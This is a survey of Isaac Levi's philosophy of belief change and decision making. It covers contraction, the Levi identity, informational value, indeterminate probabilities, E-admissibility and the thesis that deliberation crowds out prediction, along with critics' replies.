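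Levi called Peirce's aim "messianic realism" and proposed "secular realism" instead. On his view, the geologist should try to avoid error only at the next step of inquiry. If she stops believing that the rock is volcanic, she adds no belief, so she cannot add a false one. She loses only information. She may later accept that the rock is sedimentary, but by then she will no longer be certain that this is false, and she can weigh the risk of error from her new position.

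The restriction applies only to error. An inquirer seeking information may look as many steps ahead as she likes, and may give up a belief now to make room for a more informative theory later. In *How infallible but corrigible full belief is possible*, Levi (2016) amended William James's advice to seek truth and avoid error, replacing truth with information.

It is strange to care about error at the next step but not at the one after. If the geologist expects that opening her mind will probably lead her to a conclusion she now considers false, her concern for truth seems to give her a reason not to do it. Levi's main defense was that anyone who cares about error at later steps can never correct a belief. That is a good reason to reject Peirce's aim, but it doesn't explain why error should stop mattering after one step.

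Levi began as a fallibilist, someone who holds that any belief about the world might be false. He later said that in the 1960s he had coped with the problem of how people can be entitled to certainty about beliefs they may have to revise "by remaining in a fog of confusion". By 1971 he had decided that certainty and permanence were separate matters. Hansson's *Infallibility and Incorrigibility* explains the distinction as Levi drew it in *The Enterprise of Knowledge*. To treat a belief as infallible is to be as certain of it as possible now, and to treat it as incorrigible is to claim that no new evidence will ever change one's mind. Levi thought people should treat their full beliefs as infallible but not as incorrigible.

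Scheffler (1983), in *Fallible is as fallible does*, joked that Levi "now dreams the impossible dream of reviving infallibility". The usual argument against certainty is that scientists have often been certain of theories that proved false. Levi answered that anyone who calls those theories false is relying on present beliefs, and so cannot use the theories' falsity to show that present beliefs are unreliable. But the argument's premises don't have to be certain. A historian who is 95 percent sure that earlier chemists were wrong about combustion can still take their mistake as a warning. Hansson suggested that people should regard their beliefs as certain enough for now. Levi rejected this because he saw no use for a belief that falls short of certainty.

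### Was Peirce so different?

Misak, in *Peirce, Levi, and the Aims of Inquiry* (1987), argued that Levi's criticisms did not apply to Peirce and that the two men agreed about certainty, the revision of belief and the aims of inquiry. Boyd, in *Levi's Challenge and Peirce's Theory/Practice Distinction*, explains how Misak reconciles Peirce's statements. In Misak's view, Peirce allowed that a person may have no doubt at all about a belief. He denied only that the person can know it will survive to the end of inquiry, since, as Misak puts it, "the final opinion does not glow in the dark".

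Boyd objects that Peirce dismissed the bare logical possibility of error as paper doubt, and it is unclear why that possibility should begin to matter when a person stops thinking about the rock and starts thinking about her belief. Levi could go further and argue that if the geologist is certain that the rock is volcanic, she must also be certain that her belief is true, and reflecting on it gives her no new reason to doubt it. She can still admit that she doesn't know whether she will always hold the belief, but Levi called that corrigibility. If Peirce's fallibilism is no more than this, Misak is right that Peirce and Levi largely agree, and their remaining difference is over the word "fallible".

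Gava also defends Peirce's aim of reaching the final truth. Gava argues that when new evidence makes an inquirer doubt a belief, she is no longer certain of it, so she can give it up without thinking she is losing part of the truth. This is a good answer when doubt comes first. But Levi thought people sometimes have reason to give up a belief while still certain of it, and Peirce needs another answer for those cases.

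### Reasons to give up a belief

Levi used the term "contraction" for giving up a belief. One justification for contraction is that a person's beliefs have come to contradict each other. This can happen because people accept some beliefs through routines they committed to in advance, such as believing what they see or what a trusted witness reports, without weighing up each belief. A routine may then produce a belief they had ruled out. Suppose a birdwatcher is certain that there are no flamingos in her county and then sees one on a lake. She can give up the new belief, the old one, or both. According to Gava, Levi advised giving up whichever belief would mean losing less informational value, and suspending judgment between the two if the losses are equal.

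A person may also contract in order to give a rival view a fair hearing. Suppose two art historians agree that a portrait dates from the 1640s, but one is certain that Rembrandt painted it and the other that his pupil Ferdinand Bol did. Both can retreat to the view that either Rembrandt or Bol painted it in the 1640s, which is the most informative position that both already accept. Each loses some information, but neither has to accept anything he considers false. They can then study the paint together without assuming that either attribution is correct.

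In *The Fixation of Belief and Its Undoing* (1991), Levi argued that such common ground is always available in principle, because denying this would block inquiry. He used this argument against Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, who, as he read them, thought that rival scientific theories may leave no neutral position from which to compare them. Levi said that pragmatists should accept that there is no such position only "in the face of an impossibility theorem". But the common ground may be too small to be useful. If two scientists disagree about both what they are measuring and how their instruments work, they may share no evidence that could settle the dispute.

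Levi did not think that people should give up a belief whenever someone disagrees with it. Each historian is certain that the other is wrong, so he needs a reason to give up what he takes to be a truth. Seidenfeld says that the reason is respect for the other's opinion, even when one is certain it is false. Someone who does not respect his opponent's opinion on the subject has no reason to give up his own.

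### The Levi identity

Contraction is also the first step in replacing a belief with its opposite. Let K be everything a person believes. K÷¬p is what remains after she gives up the belief that p is false, K+p is K with p and its consequences added, and K*p is K revised to include p. Levi's proposal, which philosophers call the Levi identity, is

K*p = (K÷¬p) + p.

In words, to accept something she has ruled out, a person first stops believing that it is false and then adds it.

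For example, suppose a man believes that the library is closed every Monday and that today is Monday, so he believes it is closed today. Before he can add the belief that it is open today, he has to give up the belief that it is closed, along with at least one of the two beliefs that imply it. If he gives up only the belief that today is Monday, then once he adds that the library is open, he can conclude that today is not Monday. If he gives up the belief about Monday closures instead, he will conclude that the library opens on at least one Monday. The Levi identity doesn't determine which belief he should give up, so a theory of revision also needs a theory of contraction.

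The standard theory comes from a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, and is called AGM after their initials. Arló-Costa (2006), in *Rationally Choosing Beliefs*, explains that the three began with the principle that a person should lose as little information as possible. To give up a belief, she looks at the largest parts of K that do not imply it. If she kept only one of these parts, she would lose the least information, but any revision made this way would leave her with an opinion on every question. AGM therefore let her select the best of these parts and keep only what they have in common. This avoids the absurd result, but she may lose more information than she has to, so the original principle no longer justifies the method.

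Levi proposed minimizing the loss of informational value rather than the loss of information. Unlike AGM, he also considered contractions that give up more than necessary. Suppose a doctor is certain that her patient has a bacterial infection, and has ruled out both a viral infection and no infection. She now wants to give up the belief that there is an infection. Under AGM, she would reopen only the possibility that there is none, leaving her with "a bacterial infection or no infection".

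On Levi's view, the result depends on how much value she loses by reopening each possibility. Say that she loses 2 by reopening the viral infection and 5 by reopening "no infection". If losses added up, she would lose 7 by reopening both, and would do better to reopen only "no infection". But Arló-Costa and Levi, in *A Complete Characterization of a Notion of Contraction Based on Information-Value*, use a measure on which only the largest loss counts. If X and Y are what remains after two different contractions, and X ∩ Y is what they have in common, then

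V(X ∩ Y) = min(V(X), V(Y)),

where V is informational value. The doctor therefore loses 5 whether she reopens "no infection" alone or both possibilities. Levi resolved such ties by suspending judgment, so she reopens both.

A test then shows that the patient has an infection. Under AGM, the doctor is again certain that it is bacterial, though the test did not distinguish bacteria from viruses, because she never gave up the belief that if there is an infection, it is bacterial. AGM's principle of recovery requires that a person who gives up a belief and then restores it regains all her earlier beliefs. Under Levi's rule, she remains undecided between bacteria and viruses, which seems more sensible if she had no separate reason for the conditional belief. If she had stood to lose 8 rather than 2 by treating a viral infection as possible again, she would have continued to rule it out, and the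 two theories would have agreed.

They also agree in this example if she then accepts that there is no infection, since that belief rules out both kinds of infection either way. The difference matters when someone gives up a belief to investigate it, the case that interested Levi most.

Arló-Costa and Levi defended their measure by arguing that a person should suspend judgment between two equally good contractions. If losses are added together, suspending judgment loses more than either contraction, but on their measure it loses the same amount. They proved that this treatment of ties, together with two weaker assumptions, gives the minimum rule for contractions that remove the same belief. The doctor's case needs a stronger assumption, because reopening the question of a viral infection does not by itself remove the belief that there is an infection. Rott and Pagnucco (1997), in *Severe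 Withdrawal (and Recovery)*, had arrived at the same method of contraction without measuring information. According to the review of *Knowledge and Inquiry*, Rott thinks that Levi says too little about informational value to justify his constraints, and that the method is only one of several sensible ones.

### Belief as a commitment

Both theories assume that people believe everything that follows from their beliefs, which nobody does. Levi explained this assumption by treating K as a set of commitments. In Olsson's example, a woman believes that Nancy, in France, is south of Hamburg. She looks at a map and comes to believe that Helsinki is north of Hamburg. She is now committed to believing that Nancy is south of Helsinki, though she may not notice until later. Her commitments changed when she looked at the map. When she draws the conclusion, she comes closer to living up to them without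 changing them, which Levi called a change in performance.

People may fail to live up to their commitments because they cannot work out the consequences, are upset, or are not paying attention. Levi compared a commitment to a promise, though he did not think it was a moral commitment, and he held that people can have commitments they cannot meet. His theory of belief change covers only commitments.

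The distinction also let Levi depart from both Peirce and Dewey. Peirce had at first described belief and doubt as psychological states. Dewey criticized this and described inquiry as turning an indeterminate situation into a determinate one. Levi accepted the criticism but not Dewey's alternative, and described inquiry as a change in commitments.

Other philosophers, including W. V. Quine, thought that a belief is a disposition to behave in certain ways, which people acquire by responding to stimuli. If that is right, nobody decides what to believe, and it makes little sense to ask people to justify a change of belief. Levi answered that people can decide what to commit themselves to. Olsson doubts that this solves the problem, because a theory of commitments is useful for actual inquiry only if committing oneself to a belief makes one more likely to hold it, and Quine would deny that it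 does. A partial answer is that a commitment can affect how people reason even when it doesn't change how they feel. Tebben, in *Belief isn't voluntary, but commitment is*, says that someone committed to a claim must reason as if it were true. The woman in the example can make herself use the map when she plans a trip, whatever her instincts about where Helsinki is. But she needs some control over her reasoning to do that, which a strict follower of Quine might also deny.

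### Escaping from contradiction

When a person's beliefs contradict each other, nothing is consistent with them, so nothing is seriously possible for her. Gärdenfors called this condition "epistemic hell", and Olsson objected in 2003 that nobody can reason their way out of it. The birdwatcher has to compare what she would lose by giving up each belief, but she must rely on her beliefs to do so, and they now rule out every possibility.

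In *Contracting From Epistemic Hell is Routine* (2003), Levi admitted that the birdwatcher cannot escape inconsistency by deliberating. He proposed that she adopt a routine for handling contradictions while her beliefs are still consistent, as pilots do for emergencies that will leave them no time to think. She has good reason to prepare, since she knows that she sometimes makes mistakes about what she sees. It is harder to explain why her routine should ever favor a new observation over an old belief. When she adopts it, she is certain that there are no flamingos in the county, so she must expect any sighting of one to be a mistake. In the 2006 volume, Otávio Bueno suggested instead adopting a logic in which a contradiction does not imply everything.

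### The social side of knowledge

In *The Knowledge Business*, Kitcher agrees with much of this view. He accepts that doubt needs a specific reason, that philosophers should help people improve their beliefs rather than look for foundations, and that everyone relies on routines for learning from others. But he objects that Levi concentrates on the individual inquirer. Kitcher thinks pragmatists should also try to promote public knowledge and ask how to improve the public institutions that produce and spread it. According to the review of *Knowledge and Inquiry*, Levi's theory deals mainly with individuals because public systems of inquiry are bound to produce contradictions.

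Levi explained how two people with conflicting beliefs can inquire together. But his account applies only if they respect each other's opinions, and he treated that respect as a value they bring to the dispute. In practice, whether a scientist takes a rival seriously often depends on the rival's training, reputation and place of publication. Levi's theory leaves these out, so it cannot determine which rival views deserve consideration, and Kitcher's criticism applies even to the most social part of Levi's work.

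## Choosing when probabilities and values are unsettled

Levi's rule for accepting answers needs a probability for each answer, and inquirers who retreat to common ground may still disagree about the probabilities. According to standard Bayesian theory, a rational person always has exactly one probability function, which covers every proposition that bears on her choice, and exactly one utility function. Levi called this view strict Bayesianism. From the 1970s he argued that a rational person may treat many functions of either kind as permissible, even when she has to act.

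### Reasons for leaving a number open

Probabilities can be unsettled because evidence is lacking. Peirce and the statisticians R. A. Fisher and Jerzy Neyman thought that people who don't know the relevant chances should often make no probability judgment at all. Levi agreed that a definite number would be arbitrary, but he wanted such people to be able to weigh their options. In his 1974 paper *On Indeterminate Probabilities* and later in *The Enterprise of Knowledge*, he represented a person's state of belief by a set of probability functions. The set excludes only the functions she has reason to reject, and she may use any function in it to calculate expected values.

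Disagreement is another reason to leave probabilities unsettled. Suppose one economist gives a recession a probability of 0.3 and her colleague gives it 0.7. If they want to inquire together, neither figure is a neutral starting point, and neither is 0.5, which is a third opinion. They can instead treat every figure from 0.3 to 0.7 as permissible while they gather evidence, much as the two art historians gave up their rival attributions. In *Indeterminate Probability and Change of View* (2002), Levi argued that people can defend a change in prior probabilities without begging the question only if probabilities can be indeterminate in this way.

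*Hard Choices* (1986) applied the same idea to values. A council with money for one project may care about both health and education, and may have to set its budget before it has settled how to trade one against the other. A strict Bayesian would demand a definite trade-off. Levi thought the council could rationally choose while the conflict remained, because choosing an option that its values permit does not commit it to judging that option the best.

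Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, complained that Bayesians often mistook his proposal for something they already accepted. They admit that people can't state their degrees of belief to many decimal places. On their view, there is a single number in a "black box", a metaphor Levi took from the statistician I. J. Good, and a range such as 0.3 to 0.7 gives guesses about what that number is. Levi called this an imprecise probability. When a probability is indeterminate, the box contains the whole range, so even if the person knows her own mind perfectly, she can't find a single number by introspection.

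### E-admissibility

Levi held that a rational agent should choose only E-admissible options. An option a is E-admissible if, for at least one permitted probability function p and one permitted utility function u,

EU(a) ≥ EU(b) for every option b on the menu,

where EU is expected utility worked out with p and u.

Suppose an agent permits any probability p from 0.3 to 0.7 for some event E. Option 1 pays 10 if E happens, option 2 pays 10 if it does not, and option 3 pays 4 regardless. Their expected values are 10p, 10(1 − p) and 4.

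| | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Option 2 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Option 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the only alternative is option 1, option 3 is better whenever p is below 0.4, so it is E-admissible. If the only alternative is option 2, option 3 is better whenever p is above 0.6, so it is also E-admissible. But when all three are available, at least one of options 1 and 2 is worth 5 or more, whatever p is, so option 3 is never the best and the agent should not choose it. Comparing the options two at a time would not show her this, because option 3 is E-admissible in both comparisons.

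A strict Bayesian who has a single probability but is unsure what it is also rejects option 3 from the full menu. She differs from Levi's agent when the options are offered in pairs. If she takes option 3 over option 1, her p is at most 0.4, so she must take option 2 over option 3. Levi's agent may take option 3 in both pairs, because she need not use the same permitted probability each time.

Levi used E-admissibility to explain a well-known puzzle of Daniel Ellsberg's. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. A person may prefer a bet that pays $100 on red to one that pays $100 on black, yet prefer the same bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". No single probability function fits both preferences, because black would have to be both less likely and more likely than red. If she permits any probability from 0 to 2/3 for black, both bets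 in each pair are E-admissible, and her choices are rational.

Some decision theorists, including Peter Walley and Amartya Sen, preferred a weaker test, which excludes an option only if some single rival is better under every permitted function. Option 3 passes because each of its rivals is worse under some permitted function. In *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, Levi (1999) objected that this test ignores information about how much the options are worth. If option 3 were worth 6 instead of 4, it would be the best of the three whenever p was between 0.4 and 0.6. Levi would then allow it, whereas it passes the weaker test at either value.

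The arithmetic is the same for values. Suppose a clinic scores 10 for health and 0 for education, a school scores the reverse, and a community center scores 4 on both. However the council weights the two values, the center is never best. If the center scored 6 on both, it would be best under roughly equal weights, and the council could choose it. That result depends on Levi's requirement that a set of permitted functions include the weighted averages of its members. If the council permitted only the two extreme views, it could not choose the center even if the center scored 9 on both. Perhaps nobody in a divided council holds an intermediate view, and it is not obvious why the council should have to permit one.

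Levi also let any permitted probability function combine with any permitted utility function, which can produce strange results for groups. Suppose a couple, Ann and Ben, is considering flood insurance that costs 2. Ann thinks a flood is 50 percent likely but would lose only 2, while Ben thinks it is 5 percent likely but would lose 20. Each expects to lose 1 by going without insurance, so each would refuse it. But Ann's probability combined with Ben's utilities gives an expected loss of 10, which makes buying E-admissible. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish proved in 1989 that Levi's rule cannot in general preserve exactly the preferences that two such people share. Levi called the objection serious, though he thought he could answer it.

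### Choosing among the options that remain

When several options are E-admissible, the agent may apply a further test. Levi did not require any particular one, but he often discussed security, which favors the E-admissible option whose lowest expected value is highest. If only options 1 and 3 are available, their lowest expected values are 3 and 4, so an agent who cares about security takes option 3. If all three are available, only options 1 and 2 are E-admissible, and she may take either because both have a lowest expected value of 3. She uses security because expected utility has not settled the choice, and her probabilities for E stay the same, so she is not being pessimistic about E.

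She therefore takes option 3 when the only alternative is option 1, but may switch to option 1 when option 2 is added. She is like a diner who orders apple pie rather than blueberry, then switches to blueberry on hearing that there is also cherry. Levi accepted this reversal because adding option 2 means that option 3 can no longer be best. In 1982, Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin avoided such reversals by applying the security test to all the available options, which selects option 3 with or without option 2. Levi objected that no permitted probability supports that choice when all three options are available.

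His objection is clearer if the agent can also toss a fair coin to choose between options 1 and 2, which gives her an expected value of 5 whatever p is. All these theorists would prefer the toss to option 3's guaranteed 4. But if the toss is unavailable, Gärdenfors and Sahlin require option 3, and Walley allows it. Walley thought it reasonable to assume that people can randomize, and under that assumption his test and Levi's agree. Levi replied that randomized options are the exception, and that if they were always available, nobody could face a choice between just two options.

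Walley also raised a more troubling objection. One gamble wins $55 if a hypothesis is true and loses $45 if it is false. A second wins $55 if the hypothesis is false and loses $45 if it is true. A person who permits every probability for the hypothesis and cares about security refuses the first gamble, and later refuses the second. She gains nothing, though accepting both would have earned her $10 for certain. A strict Bayesian would have accepted at least one of them.

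Levi answered that if she expects both offers, she should consider them together and accept both. If she doesn't expect the second, she has nothing to worry about when she refuses the first. This answer works even if she can't commit herself in advance. Once she has the first gamble, adding the second guarantees her $10, so security favors accepting it. She can foresee this, and also that she will refuse the second gamble if she refuses the first, so she accepts the first. The answer is less comforting if such offers keep surprising her, because she may repeatedly pass up sure gains without making a mistake that Levi's theory recognizes.

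### Why deliberation crowds out prediction

The agents in these examples have probabilities for events but none for their own choices. Levi thought this was right, and his slogan for it was that deliberation crowds out prediction. The German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had argued for a similar view in 1977, and Levi credited Spohn and Seidenfeld with pushing him toward it. The thesis has a weak and a strong form:

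- In the weak form, a person who is choosing must regard each of her options as a serious possibility. Someone who is certain that she won't resign is not deciding whether to resign.
- In the strong form, she should not assign her options any credal probability, not even an indeterminate one. She can be certain only that she will choose one of them.

Neither form prevents her from predicting what other people will choose, or what she will choose later.

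Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, supported the strong form with an argument about bets. Suppose an agent values option a at 20 and option b at 12. Someone offers her a bet, at price P, that pays 10 if she chooses a. She now has four options:

| | Accept the bet | Refuse the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a | 30 − P | 20 |
| Choose b | 12 − P | 12 |

At any price below 10, she does best by accepting the bet and choosing a. At 10 she breaks even on the bet, and above 10 she refuses it. The most she would pay is the full stake, so her betting rate is 10/10 = 1. If betting rates measure credal probabilities, she is certain that she will choose a. By the weak thesis, b is then no longer an option. The same reasoning removes every inferior option, so only admissible options are available and principles of rational choice have nothing to rule out. Levi avoided this result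 by denying that the options have probabilities.

Levi did not claim that rejecting his conclusion was self-contradictory. Someone could reject it by accepting that principles of choice never exclude any option, or by saying that her probabilities for her own options have nothing to do with how she bets. Levi considered probabilities with no connection to betting a "useless epiphenomenon".

### The dispute with Rabinowicz and Hájek

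Levi wrote the 2007 paper for his friend Rabinowicz's sixtieth birthday, in reply to Rabinowicz's criticism. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), Rabinowicz pointed out that the agent is willing to pay the full stake only for the combination of choosing *a* and betting on it. A motorist behind a slow truck may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but if he doubts that he will change lanes, he isn't willing just to accelerate. Similarly, if the agent has any doubt that she will choose *a*, betting on it at full price can only lose her money. To find her betting rate, Rabinowicz argued, one must ask what she would pay for the bet on its own.

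Levi answered that this confuses two situations. If the agent controls whether she does a, accepting the bet and doing a is one of her options, and she has no room to doubt that she can carry it out. If she does not control it, she may be unsure what she will do and bet accordingly, but she isn't deliberating about a. This defends the betting argument well, but it doesn't show that she has no probabilities for her options. Rabinowicz accepted that a deliberating agent has no betting rates for her options that measure her beliefs, and concluded that probabilities are not always betting rates. Levi conceded that his argument assumed they were.

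They also disagreed about whether such probabilities have any use. Rabinowicz suggested that an agent can save time by not thinking much about options she is unlikely to choose. He also cited the story of a man who must choose which city to hide in from Death, who has predicted his choice. The more the man leans toward Damascus, the more likely it is that Death is waiting there, and the better another city looks. His probability for his own choice is hard to call useless, since it affects how dangerous he thinks each city is.

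Alan Hájek attacked the thesis more broadly in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), arguing that people can rationally have probabilities for their options and that these could play many roles in decision theory. In one of his examples, a diner assigns a probability of 1/2 to choosing red wine that evening. If Levi is right, this probability vanishes when she starts to deliberate and another appears when she decides, though Bayesians think that only evidence should change a probability. Hájek also found it odd that onlookers can predict her choice while she cannot, since she usually knows more about herself than they do.

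Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that such gaps are common. A detective who was 75 percent sure that the butler did it has no settled degree of belief while she is thinking through new evidence. They add that a person who asks herself what she is going to do normally looks at the reasons for doing it, rather than studying herself as an observer would. They concede that the thesis fails if a stored estimate from before deliberation counts as a degree of belief. In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019), they argue that Levi's dispute with another critic, James Joyce, is also largely about words. The blog post *Does deliberation limit prediction?* quotes Joyce as agreeing that "I am likely to do it, so I should" is always bad reasoning. He thought there was no need to ban the probabilities, because they drop out of expected utility calculations.

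The weak thesis is also open to challenge. In *Prediction and Decision*, an April draft, Hieronymi (2026) describes a woman whose best friend is sure that the woman will decide to adopt a child. The woman trusts her friend and becomes sure too, before she has made the decision. Hieronymi sees no reason why she must lose this confidence to decide. In Hieronymi's view, a choice is open if the outcome depends on the decision, even when the person is certain how she will decide.

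If Hieronymi is right, Levi's betting argument fails at its last step, because an agent who is certain that she will choose a can still have b as an option. Levi could reply that to evaluate b, she has to add "I do b" to her full beliefs, which produces a contradiction if she is certain that she will do a instead. But this shows only that she must set her certainty aside while she considers b, as people do whenever they reason about what would have happened if things had gone differently.

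### Newcomb's problem and rival decision theories

Levi used the thesis against two leading theories of choice. Richard Jeffrey's theory, often called evidential decision theory, assigns probabilities to all propositions, including those about what the agent will do. It evaluates an act by how good things are likely to be, given that she performs it. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it is likely to bring about. The two theories disagree in Newcomb's problem, the standard example, where an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. Evidential theorists usually take one box, because those who do tend to find the million. Causal theorists take both, because the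 choice can't change what is already in the closed box.

Levi argued that this is not a proper decision problem. As he read the story, the predictor is reliable in the sense that its predictions usually come true. Say that 99 percent of them do, of either kind. To evaluate taking one box, the agent needs the reverse figure, the probability that the predictor foresaw this choice, given that she makes it. That depends on q, her probability that it predicted one box. If q is 0.01, for instance, the figure is only 0.5. But once she has a value for q, the probability that she takes one box is

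0.99q + 0.01(1 − q),

so she has predicted her own choice while deliberating.

An evidential theorist can avoid this by describing the predictor as right 99 percent of the time given either choice. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) uses such conditional probabilities, and distinguishes the chooser's from those of an outside observer who knows the predictor's record. The calculation then needs no probability for the choice itself. The expected value is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. Levi had no objection in principle to such a calculation, since he accepted theories that use only the probabilities of consequences given each option. Rabinowicz had made the same point in defense of evidential theory, and Levi granted it but still rejected Jeffrey's version.

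Causal theorists have more trouble with the new description. If they assign a probability to the closed box being full, the agent can combine it with the predictor's 99 percent reliability and calculate how likely she is to take one box. But they can reply that they don't need to assign one, because taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whether the closed box is full or empty. Levi's thesis therefore undermines the dispute over Newcomb's problem less than he claimed.

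The economist Peter Hammond argued that rational people must be able to rank all their options, which the agents in Levi's theory often cannot do. Hammond assumed that making a series of choices is equivalent to choosing a complete plan at the start. Levi rejected this assumption because a person's later choices are not yet options for her, and she can only predict them. His reason is also a problem for Levi's own advice to the person who expects Walley's two gambles. Unless both gambles are offered at once, she can't choose to accept both, and must decide on the first by predicting what she will do when offered the second.
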